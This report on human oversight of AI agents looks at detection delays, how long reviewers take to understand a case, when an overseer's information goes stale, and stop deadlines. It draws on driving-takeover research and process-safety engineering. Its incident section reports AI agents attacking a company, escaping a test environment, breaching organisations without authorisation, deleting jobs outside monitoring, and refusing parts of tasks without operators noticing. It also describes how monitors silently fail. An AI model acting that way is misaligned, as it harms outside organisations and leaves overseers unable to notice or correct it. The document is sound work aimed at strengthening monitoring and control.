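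One reason to review after the fact is that live checks add computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, at first added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what the light check flagged. Live checks may therefore be affordable for many companies, although spotting a fault spread across a day of actions could take more computing than checking a single reply.

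### Delays in the incidents of 2026

The figures developers publish cover cases their monitors were set up to catch. Incidents show how long detection takes when a fault gets past the monitor or when there is no monitor.

In March, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates for that attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates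 the earliest of those evaluations to April.

In late July, AI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing them. Anthropic's August risk report, covered in a news report on Webull, includes a milder case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task without their operators noticing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
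|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's agent exposes data | March | Two hours later | – |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, seven to nine days later | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | July, about three to four months after the earliest | July 30 |
| Models act on the live internet in AISI's tests | July 25–28 | – | August 4, seven to ten days later |
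| Claude agents refuse parts of a task | Between February and July | Three days later | Mid-August |

A dash means the accounts named here give no date. For OpenAI, "noticed" means the day the company found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack four days earlier.

Anthropic did not find its breaches through routine monitoring either. It investigated because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

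The queue formula does not explain delays like these, because no alert had reached a reviewer. ai.rud.is recounts another such case from Anthropic's risk report. An agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

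The risk report also describes a case of misuse by people, not an agent, in which detection was slow but the response was fast. In April, contractors at outside data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including one that they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so halving the response time would have shortened those two weeks by at most 45 minutes.

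A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biological content were off for Anthropic's traffic from outside companies that supply human feedback. The setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A reviewer who receives few flags can't tell whether the monitor is broken or there was little to flag. The company in the worked case should therefore keep planting faults after its first round of measurements, and check the monitor whenever a planted fault doesn't reach the queue.

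This list of incidents includes only faults that someone eventually found and made public, so it is a biased sample of detection delays and probably omits the longest ones.

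## Allowing time for a person to understand and decide

In the worked case, about 59 minutes after the first bad edit, the reviewer opens the case that reveals the fault. Reading it and deciding what to do take ten minutes on average, and the stop command takes another minute, so the agent stops after about 70 minutes. But the ten minutes is only the time the reviewer usually spends. A reviewer who cleared each case in two minutes would shorten the loop delay but might have little idea what the agent was doing.

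Once a case has come through the queue, the human part of the delay consists of four activities:

- noticing the case and turning to it from other work;
- rebuilding the process model, which means working out what the agent has done and what state the records are in now;
- choosing a response;
- acting, for example by pressing a stop button.

A log can record when the reviewer opened a case and when they clicked, but not how much of the time in between they spent understanding the case and deciding what to do. A reviewer who clears a case in five seconds may have recognised a harmless pattern they have seen fifty times, or may not have read the case. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives a related warning against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

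Some responses take longer to decide on than others. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand. In one example, a car is parking itself and the driver sees young children approaching. Pausing the car until they have passed takes little thought. Steering by hand to keep the car off the soil around a tree takes more, and changing the car's settings for that one manoeuvre takes more still. Similarly, the company's reviewer needs little thought to stop the agent but much more to decide which records to restore.

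### How quickly drivers take over

Automated driving is the best-measured case of a person stepping in for a machine. The car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from the signal, or from the hazard if there was no signal, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown.

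Some of the studies changed one condition and compared the results:

| Change | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time before the deadline | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver is doing a hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
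| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| The request includes a sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The effects of sound and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies.

In the first row, a later deadline lengthens take-over time because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, drivers use the spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Take-over time therefore reflects how quickly people think they need to act, as well as how quickly they can. Very short take-over times can be a bad sign, because they tend to occur in emergencies, and several studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. The reviewer's ten minutes is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be the time that a case requires or the time that a reviewer with a long queue feels able to give it.

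Slow responses cause the most trouble, and an average also obscures them. Where the mean take-over time was long, individual times varied more. The averages left out drivers who never responded, so they understate how long people take. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, reported by Claims Journal (2017), drivers in no particular hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. They concluded that designers should allow for the full range instead of the mean or median.

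### How long drivers take to understand the traffic

These figures all measure when the driver acted, but a driver can act before understanding the traffic. TinyFish, in a commentary on human review of AI agents, describes a simulator study of 79 people. Drivers who had been reading or watching a video were no slower to grip the wheel than those who had watched the road, but they then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, which examines how long drivers take to steady the car, cites three earlier studies as evidence that reaction time is not enough to judge how well a driver takes over.

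These drivers lacked situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving and comprehending what matters in one's surroundings. It is close to having an up-to-date process model. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports an experiment in which people watched traffic clips of different lengths and rebuilt each scene from memory. Longer clips gave them a better idea of how many cars were around them, until the improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. That is roughly three to four times the average take-over time. The participants had nothing to do during the clips but watch, and knowing how many cars are nearby is only part of knowing what those cars will do next.

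*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a study by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, used a driving simulator to test awareness of danger more directly. Fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself, and then had either four or six seconds' warning before they had to drive. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked at places where a hazard might emerge. Drivers with four seconds' warning looked at 29% of these places, and those with six seconds looked at 47%. Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

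Designers of automated cars therefore have to allow more than the take-over time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) call the extra time a buffer. They subtracted the take-over time from the warning time that each of ten studies recommended giving drivers. The average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds.

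This buffer is a safety margin derived from what each study recommended, and the studies judged a good take-over in different ways. TinyFish describes it as the time a person needs after responding before the outcome becomes acceptable, which wrongly implies that it is a measured period of impaired driving. The ten buffers range from about 4 to 12 seconds. The review supports the general claim that understanding a situation and manoeuvring safely take longer than a first response, but the 6.00-second figure depends heavily on which studies were included.

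Liang and colleagues also propose that extra time helps only up to a point. Drivers who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. The reviewers draw this relationship as an upside-down U, with the best outcomes in the middle, and describe the experiments needed to measure it.

### What watching does to attention and skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are needed. A 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris examined the related out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it lose situation awareness and then struggle to step in when the machine fails.

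In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current AI agents have the same effect on their overseers, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who hand over the difficult parts of their work also get less practice at the judgement that oversight requires.

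This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Its account of the out-of-the-loop problem is based on research on earlier kinds of automation. For coding agents, it cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. It also cites developers' complaints that supervising agents is dull, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. That last result is only indirect evidence, because writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent.

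Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. TinyFish cites an observational study at four endoscopy centres, where the detection rate for adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began to use AI regularly. An observational study cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

Mitchell and colleagues go furthest in suggesting that poor oversight could make agents worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper describes this as a potential feedback loop, which is plausible, but does not test whether it happens.

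Approval fatigue makes delay figures look better, because tired reviewers read less and click sooner, which lowers the average review time. Loss of skill may lengthen reviews, since a reviewer who no longer knows the customer records well needs longer to see what is wrong with them. Both could be happening even if the average stays steady. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that do not rise when the agent's work gets more complicated.

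### From driving to reading an agent's record

Take-over times from driving studies are a poor guide to how long the company's reviewer needs. Even for driving, times measured in simulators are a poor guide to times on the road, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues accept that their times may not match those on the road, though they expect the effects to be in the same direction.

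A driver can also see most of what matters by looking around, while the reviewer has to infer the present state of the database from a record of past actions. By the time the reviewer opens the case, the agent has taken nearly 1,200 actions. Reading them at two seconds each would take 40 minutes, during which the agent would take another 800. TinyFish counts roughly 17,600 actions in July's attack by OpenAI's agents before responders cut off their access, which would take almost ten hours to read at the same pace.

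Reviewers look at the flagged edits, a sample of the others and perhaps a summary, so their understanding depends on what they select. Looking at the road for 12 seconds is probably enough for a driver to see the nearby cars, but a reviewer can read for 12 minutes and miss the one edit needed to understand the rest, particularly if the agent's summary omits it.

Nothing in the driving research suggests that a reviewer would also need two or three times as long to understand a case as to respond to it. Understanding probably still takes longer than responding, and the time needed probably still varies widely between people and depends on whether they are busy with something else. The company has to find its own figure for understanding time, rather than take either the seconds or the ratio from driving.

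### Measuring understanding time

The traffic-clip experiment gives a good model for this. The company can show people the record of a real case for a limited time, take it away, and test what they understood:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Old cases that somebody has fully investigated will do, and so will planted faults. Half should contain a real fault and half should be harmless, so that stopping the agent every time earns only half marks.
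2. Freeze each record as it stood when the case would have reached the reviewer, with the same screens and summaries that the reviewer would see.
3. Give different people different lengths of time with each case. Nobody should see the same case twice, because they would remember the answer.
4. Ask whether the agent should stop, which records it has damaged, what it will probably do next, and what a stop would leave half-finished.
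5. Mark the answers against those of an investigator who had as long as they wanted.

Participants should write down their own view before they see the agent's explanation of its work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this in ordinary reviews too, because people who see an AI system's answer first tend to agree with it. In a test, the written view also shows whether a participant understood the record or merely repeated the explanation.

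The company could add a comparison group of people who had followed the agent from the start. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* used this design for driving. Some drivers took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, and others drove themselves throughout. The second group's results show how much an attentive person can know about the situation, which may be much less than everything.

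Suppose the company prepares 40 cases and borrows enough colleagues who know the records to make a group of ten. Each person reviews 20 cases, four at each of five lengths of time, so that every case gets one review at each length. This takes each person about three and a half hours, plus the time to answer the questions. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Time with the record | Right about whether to stop the agent | Right about the damage and what the agent would do next |
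|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 5 minutes | 32 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| 10 minutes | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| 15 minutes | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| 20 minutes | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

After two minutes, people did little better than the 20 correct answers expected from guessing. If the company requires nine reviews in ten to be right, a decision to stop needs ten minutes and a decision about repairs needs 15. The reviewer's usual ten minutes would therefore be too short for decisions about repairs. Plotting the scores against time shows where extra reading stops helping. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* similarly uses a model to predict drivers' awareness from the time since the handover.

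Because the sample is small, 36 right answers out of 40 could plausibly reflect a true success rate from about 77% to 96%. A careful company would therefore test more cases or allow more than ten minutes. It should also look at the cases that people got wrong. If they were mostly the longest records, using the same understanding time for every case would leave too little time for the long ones.

A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on every case could handle four an hour, but five arrive, so the queue would grow. The company could avoid this by first asking the reviewer only whether to stop the agent. Someone can work out the repairs once the agent is no longer damaging records.

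People probably do better in such a test than at work. They know that half the test cases contain a fault, whereas most cases in a real queue may be harmless. Expecting a fault may help them, since drivers were faster when they could anticipate the request. People taking the test are also fresh, so the company can run some of the tests in the last hour of a shift. It can also time ordinary reviews to see whether the reviewer stops reading well before the ten minutes indicated by the test.

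The planted faults that test the monitor can also show whether the reviewer recognises what is wrong with a case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes such as performance reviews, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer whose manager rewards longer reviews can leave each case open on the screen without examining it any further.

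## Estimating when the overseer's picture is out of date

A reviewer who reads a record for ten minutes ends up with a picture of the agent that is at least ten minutes old. In the worked case, something that matters to the reviewer's decision changes every ten minutes on average, so the picture may be wrong before the reviewer finishes reading. The company therefore needs to know how old information can be before a decision based on it becomes unreliable. That limit depends on whether the facts change suddenly, as when a colleague starts a repair, or gradually, as the number of corrupted records does.

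### Facts that change at random moments

The simplest model assumes that relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of r per minute, and that one change makes the next neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Divide the time t since the report into n short steps. The chance of no change in one step is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt):

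```
  chance that a report of age t still holds  =  exp(−r × t)

  longest age for a required chance p        =  −ln(p) ÷ r
```

With one change every ten minutes, r is 0.1 per minute. For a 90% chance of being current, the overseer's information must be no older than 0.105 ÷ 0.1 minutes, or about 63 seconds.

| Age of the report | Chance that it still holds |
|---|---|
| 63 seconds | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 61% |
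| 10 minutes | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 59 minutes | 0.3% |

The last row is the average time from the first bad edit until the reviewer opens the case. Each probability is the chance that nothing relevant has changed. The chance that the decision is still right may be higher, because a decision can still be right after some relevant changes.

The information also has to stay accurate until the response takes effect. A stop command takes a minute to work, which leaves three of the 63 seconds. A reviewer can't read a case in that time, but can recheck the one or two most important facts just before sending a command.

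Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, used the same formula for search engines' copies of web pages, which go out of date when the pages change. They followed 270 websites for more than four months and found that a model of random changes fit the pages well. They also calculated how often a copy is right if software refreshes it at regular intervals. In the worked case, a dashboard that refreshed every ten minutes would be right 63% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it would have to refresh about every two minutes, and even then the chance of it being right would fall to 81% just before each refresh. If the reviewer instead refreshed the dashboard at random times, still every ten minutes on average, it would be right only half the time.

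When a decision depends on several facts, the rates at which they change add up. Suppose that, on average, the agent moves to another group of customers every 15 minutes and a colleague begins a repair every 30 minutes, so a relevant change happens every 10 minutes. A decision that depends only on the repairs can use information up to 3.2 minutes old.

Cho and Garcia-Molina found that checking the fastest-changing facts most often can leave a monitor's information less up to date overall than checking every fact equally often. Suppose one fact changes every minute, another changes every hour, and the monitor can make ten checks an hour. If it divides the checks in proportion to the rates of change, each fact is up to date about 16% of the time. If it gives each fact five checks, the average rises to 49%, because the slow fact is now up to date 91% of the time. The fast fact is rarely up to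 date under either schedule, so a decision that depends on it needs a live reading.

### Quantities that drift

Other facts change a little all the time. A reviewer who knows how many records were corrupted at 2 p.m., and how fast the damage usually grows, can predict the number at 2:15. The prediction will be slightly wrong because the growth is not perfectly smooth, and the error gets larger as the damage grows.

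Let a be the growth rate and s² the noise strength, meaning the variance (average squared error) that random variation adds each minute. Noise that entered the system u minutes ago has since grown by a factor of exp(au), and its variance by exp(2au). Adding up the noise from every moment since the report gives:

```
  error variance after t      =  s² × (exp(2at) − 1) ÷ (2a)

  longest age for a limit V   =  ln(1 + 2aV ÷ s²) ÷ (2a)
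```

If there is no growth, errors only accumulate. The variance is then s²t, and the longest tolerable age is V ÷ s².

In the worked case, the damage doubles every 15 minutes, so a is ln(2) ÷ 15, or 0.046 per minute. The example has no figure for noise, so suppose that s² is 400, which makes the typical error 20 records after one minute. The typical error is the square root of the variance:

| Age of the count | Errors grow (a = 0.046) | No growth (a = 0) | Errors shrink (a = −0.046) |
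|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 records | 45 records | 40 records |
| 15 minutes | 114 | 77 | 57 |
| 30 minutes | 255 | 110 | 64 |
| 60 minutes | 1,051 | 155 | 66 |

The last column describes a quantity that keeps returning to its usual level, such as a backlog that software holds near a target. The error in a report on it levels off at 66, so if the company can accept a typical error of 100, the report never becomes too old. *Age of Information*, a survey by Yates, Sun and colleagues of research on how fresh information is, describes the same contrast between stable systems, where the error levels off, and unstable ones, where it grows exponentially.

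With the same limit of 100, a count of the corrupted records is usable for 13 minutes if the damage grows and 25 minutes if it does not. Relaxing the limit to 200 extends the usable time to only 25 minutes with growth, but to 100 minutes without it. With growth, each further doubling of the limit adds less than 15 minutes, which is how long the damage takes to double.

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the original count were exact and the reviewer knew the growth rate. If the original count was off by 20 records, that mistake alone would put the prediction off by 320 after an hour. The noise probably also increases as the damage spreads. A reviewer who made no prediction and treated an hour-old count of 100 as current would miss 1,500 corrupted records.

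Yates and colleagues add that the error depends on the report's age alone only if the timing of reports is independent of what the process is doing. A monitor that reports whenever the count moves by 50 does not meet this condition, which is useful because an hour without a report is evidence that little has changed. The reviewer can rely on that evidence only if they know the monitor is working.

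### Why more reports can make the picture older

In 2012, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced a measure of freshness called the age of information. It is how long ago the receiver's newest information was collected. If a report takes 20 minutes to reach the reviewer, the age falls to 20 minutes when it arrives, then rises minute by minute until a newer one does. The age rises whether or not anything has changed, so an hour-old report on an idle agent may still be accurate.

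Age of information differs from the delay of a single report because it also counts the gaps between reports. Suppose that every case the reviewer reads updates their general picture of the agent. For the same queue model that gave the reviewer's waiting time, Yates and colleagues give the average age as:

```
  average age  =  (1 ÷ μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ))
```

Here, μ is the number of reports the reviewer can handle per hour (six in the worked example), and ρ is the share of that capacity in use.

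| Reports arriving an hour | Average age of the reviewer's picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 35 minutes |
| 4 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 64 minutes |
| 5.5 | 122 minutes |

The reviewer's information is most current, on average, when reports arrive at about 53% of the reviewer's capacity, or 3.2 reports an hour. At one report an hour, the information goes out of date during the long gaps between reports. At five an hour, reports wait in the queue and are old by the time the reviewer reads them. Keeping the reviewer busy would take many more than 3.2 reports an hour, while moving each case quickly would take fewer.

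If each new report replaced the one waiting, the average age of the reviewer's information at five reports an hour would fall from 64 minutes to 25, without the reviewer reading any faster. Replacing reports suits routine status updates but not alerts, because a discarded alert might be the only one that reveals the fault. Interrupting the reviewer for every new report can leave many unfinished. If five reports arrive an hour and each takes exactly ten minutes to read, the reviewer would finish only 43% of them.

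Reading time limits how current the reviewer's picture can be. Even if a fresh report arrived whenever the reviewer finished the last one, and each took exactly 10 minutes to read, the picture would be between 10 and 20 minutes old.

The calculation also assumes that people use the information they receive. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no agent acted on the evidence against the error in 88% of the failed runs that contained such evidence. Human reviewers may do better, but they can't use a new report to correct their picture until they notice what it contradicts.

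### How many reports a system can lose

Some reports never arrive, perhaps because a monitor crashes or a network drops a message. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) studied how such losses affect the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. The filter predicts the next value and corrects the prediction with each noisy measurement. In their model, each measurement arrives with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They proved that if the process is unstable, the average squared error can grow without bound when the arrival probability is at or below a critical value.

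In the simplest case, the overseer tracks a single quantity, and the error in its estimate grows by a factor of α between reports. A lost report leaves that growth uncorrected, which multiplies the error's variance by α². On average, the variance carried from one step to the next is therefore multiplied by the chance of loss times α². If that product is 1 or more, the average error keeps growing, so the share of reports that arrive has to exceed 1 − 1/α².

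Sinopoli and colleagues used a growth factor of 1.25, which gives a threshold of 36%. In their simulation, the error grew dramatically when 30% of measurements arrived, but not when 40% did. For the damage in the worked case, the threshold depends on how often the monitor reports:

| Time between reports | Growth of errors between reports | Share of reports that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.05 times | More than 9% |
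| 5 minutes | 1.26 times | More than 37% |
| 15 minutes | 2 times | More than 75% |
| 30 minutes | 4 times | More than 94% |

Sinopoli and colleagues treat a long delay as a loss, because data has to arrive in time for someone to use it. In the worked case, the reviewer finishes only 22% of cases within 15 minutes of their arrival. If a report sent every 15 minutes had to wait in that queue, and any that took more than 15 minutes counted as lost, the company would fall far short of 75%. Counting late reports as lost is somewhat too harsh, because they still show how bad the damage was earlier.

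The error is not always huge when its average is unbounded. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) showed that below the threshold the error still settles into a stable pattern, as long as some reports arrive and the process meets the usual technical conditions. The average is infinite because rare, long runs of lost reports produce enormous errors. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold also depends on how error is measured. For the average size of the error instead of its square, the same argument gives 1 − 1/α, which lowers the threshold in the 2004 example from 36% to 20%.

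The company should therefore treat the threshold as a warning about long gaps rather than a sharp cutoff, particularly since in practice reports tend to be lost several in a row. A monitor that crashes loses every report until someone restarts it, so the company should also set a maximum gap between reports.

The simple threshold does not always apply when several linked quantities change at once. Mo and Sinopoli note in *A Characterization of the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the 2004 paper gave upper and lower bounds for that case, but no general formula for the exact value. Park and Sahai later found in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that slightly random timing almost always makes the threshold depend only on the fastest-growing part of the system. Regular measurements can do worse if they keep catching a repeating pattern at the same point.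 Similarly, a monitor that checks an agent on the hour could miss a job that the agent always runs at half past. Varying the time of each check by a few minutes would avoid this while keeping most of the benefit of a regular schedule.

### Estimating the rate of change from an agent's logs

All these estimates need a rate, which depends on what the company counts. A change is relevant if knowing about it could alter the decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming a user account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything that mattered outside the agent. Counting every action would give a 90% age limit of 1.4 seconds, while counting only the two relevant changes gives 70 seconds, though two events are far too few for a reliable rate.

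For the reviewer in the worked case, relevant changes might include a new instruction or permission for the agent, a move to another group of customers, or the start of a repair. The agent's own log would show only some of these, so the company also has to search the database's history and staff activity records. The rate is the number of relevant changes divided by the time covered. If the company finds 48 changes in eight hours, the rate is six an hour, as in the worked case. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to eight an hour, which puts the 90% age limit between 48 and 86 seconds. If the company found no changes in eight hours, the rate could still be as high as three every eight hours, for an age limit of about 17 minutes.

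Some logs contain only periodic snapshots, so several changes between two snapshots look like one. If the true rate is one change every ten minutes and the company compares snapshots taken ten minutes apart, 63% of the pairs will differ. Counting each difference as one change would give an estimate of one change every 16 minutes. The company can correct for this by calculating the rate as −ln(1 − share of pairs that differ) ÷ time between snapshots.

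### Changes that come in bursts

The formula exp(−rt) fails when one change makes another more likely. Suppose the 48 changes came in eight bursts of six, with each burst lasting two minutes and bursts starting at random times, about one an hour. The average rate is still one change every ten minutes. Between bursts, a report has a 90% chance of holding for about six minutes and a 61% chance of holding for half an hour. During a burst, changes come every 20 seconds on average, so a report has a 90% chance of holding for only about two seconds.

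The 63-second limit is too strict most of the time, but it is 30 times too long during a burst, which is probably when the reviewer is most likely to be making decisions. A fault triggers alerts, colleagues start repairs, and someone may change the agent's permissions, all within a few minutes.

Changes can also be more regular than the formula assumes. If the agent switched customer groups exactly every ten minutes, a report collected at a random moment would have a 90% chance of still being right 60 seconds later, almost the same as the formula gives. But after ten minutes it would certainly be wrong, whereas the formula gives it a 37% chance of being right. Li and Loguinov, in *Stochastic Models of Pull-Based Data Replication in P2P Systems*, derive the chance that a copy is up to date from the timing of both changes and refreshes, without assuming that changes follow a Poisson process.

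The company can replay its logs instead of choosing a model. For a few hundred past reports, it checks what share were still true after one minute, five minutes and so on. It should do this separately for ordinary periods and for the minutes after an alert. If the two results differ greatly, it should set the age limit for incidents using only the reports from after alerts.

### When an old picture is good enough

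The 90% standard is a choice, and it should depend on how much the company would lose from a wrong decision. Suppose it would lose one unit of work by stopping a healthy agent and the equivalent of 20 by leaving a faulty one running. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is still faulty is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. At a rate of one relevant change every ten minutes, the chance that a reported fault is still present stays above that level for 30 minutes.

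For a command that deletes records, the losses could be reversed, with 20 units for a wrong approval and one for an unnecessary wait. The overseer should then approve only if the chance that the report still holds is more than 20 in 21, or about 95%, and could rely on the report for only 29 seconds.

The 30-minute estimate is probably too short for a decision to stop the agent, because it treats every relevant change as if it fixed the fault. A reviewer who wants to stop the agent needs to know that it is faulty, which usually remains true until someone fixes it, but not which customers it has reached. They should still check that stopping it would not leave linked records half-changed. Approving a single command requires much more detail, including what the command will affect and whether anyone else is working on the same records.

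Stopping the agent also helps the rest of the reviewer's information stay accurate for longer, because the agent is no longer changing anything. Suppose the only relevant change left is a colleague starting a repair, which happens on average once every 30 minutes. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes working out what to restore then has a 61% chance that the picture is still accurate at the end, compared with 22% if the agent had kept running.

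## Setting a deadline for stopping the agent

The company used STPA to derive a requirement that its agent stop within X minutes of the start of a fault. Engineers in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, calculate a similar figure called the process safety time. It is the time from a failure until the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes this definition from IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants.

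In the worked case, the hazardous event is the database passing 6,400 corrupted records. The damage starts at 100 records and doubles every 15 minutes:

```
  6,400 ÷ 100  =  64  =  2⁶, or six doublings

  6 doublings × 15 minutes  =  90 minutes
```

X is therefore 90 minutes, during which the agent takes 1,800 actions. Half of the permitted damage happens in the last 15 minutes, so for most of that time the fault looks much less urgent than it is.

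Akintoye and Harrow first estimate the time from an alarm to the hazard by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the limit by the rate of change. This works for a tank that fills steadily, but it would badly mislead the company. The number of corrupted records rises by 100 in the first 15 minutes, and at that rate it would take almost 16 hours to reach the limit. Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates against a computer simulation of the plant, which allows for changing rates. The company should measure the damage several times, because it can't tell from two counts whether the damage is growing steadily or doubling.

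### How much time is left after the alert

An automatic safety system in a plant has a sensor, a logic unit that determines whether to act, and a final element, such as a valve, that carries out the action. The system acts only when a measurement reaches a set value, called the trip point. Part of the process safety time passes before then, and all three components have to respond in the time that remains.

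PTQ (2025), a refining industry magazine, gives an example from a steam plant at a UK refinery. Sprayed water cools the steam to protect the pipes downstream. If all the spray water fails, the pipe wall reaches its limit of 280°C after 5 minutes 6 seconds. The steam heats up faster and reaches 400°C, the trip point for the safety system, after 3 minutes 47 seconds. This leaves 1 minute 19 seconds to shut a valve, and the safety system needs an estimated 15 to 60 seconds. The margin could disappear if the parts are slow, since a temperature sensor can take up to 40 seconds to respond and a valve up to two seconds per inch of its size.

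For a milder failure, the engineers chose a lower trip point, which the steam passes after 44 seconds, but made the system wait another five minutes before acting in case the ordinary controls recovered. The wait avoids unnecessary shutdowns and still leaves 72 seconds to respond. The company's monitor makes the same trade-off when it collects more evidence before raising an alert.

Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a note on these automatic systems (SIF stands for safety instrumented function), writes the rule as an inequality. The response times of the sensor, the logic and the final element must add up to less than the process safety time, minus an allowance for a trip point that is slightly off. For the company, the corresponding steps are delivering the alert, reviewing the case and stopping the agent. The mean detection delay is 9.2 minutes and the mean time in the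 queue and review is 60, as calculated earlier from the monitor's evidence and the reviewer's workload:

```
  deliver + review + stop  <  available time − detection delay

        0 + 60 + 1         <  90 − 9.2

        61 minutes         <  80.8 minutes
```

The example has no figure for how long software takes to deliver the alert, so it uses zero, and the real total would be a little higher.

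Dearden counts the process safety time from the trip point, because nobody may know when the failure began, whereas IEC 61511 counts it from the failure. Either works if everything on the other side of the comparison starts at the same moment:

| Clock starts when | Time left, on average | Steps that must fit | Time they take, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | 90 minutes | Detection, queue, review, stop | 70.2 minutes |
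| The monitor raises the alert | 80.8 minutes | Queue, review, stop | 61 minutes |
| The reviewer opens the case | 30.8 minutes | Review, stop | 11 minutes |

Every row leaves 19.8 minutes to spare. Subtracting the 61 minutes after the alert from the 90 minutes after the fault would give 29 minutes, which is about nine too many because the two times are measured from different starting points.

### How long an operator needs to answer an alarm

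If a person rather than a logic unit has to respond, the time allowed must also cover noticing and understanding the problem. Akintoye and Harrow cite EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, which recommends giving an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that counts as a layer of safety protection.

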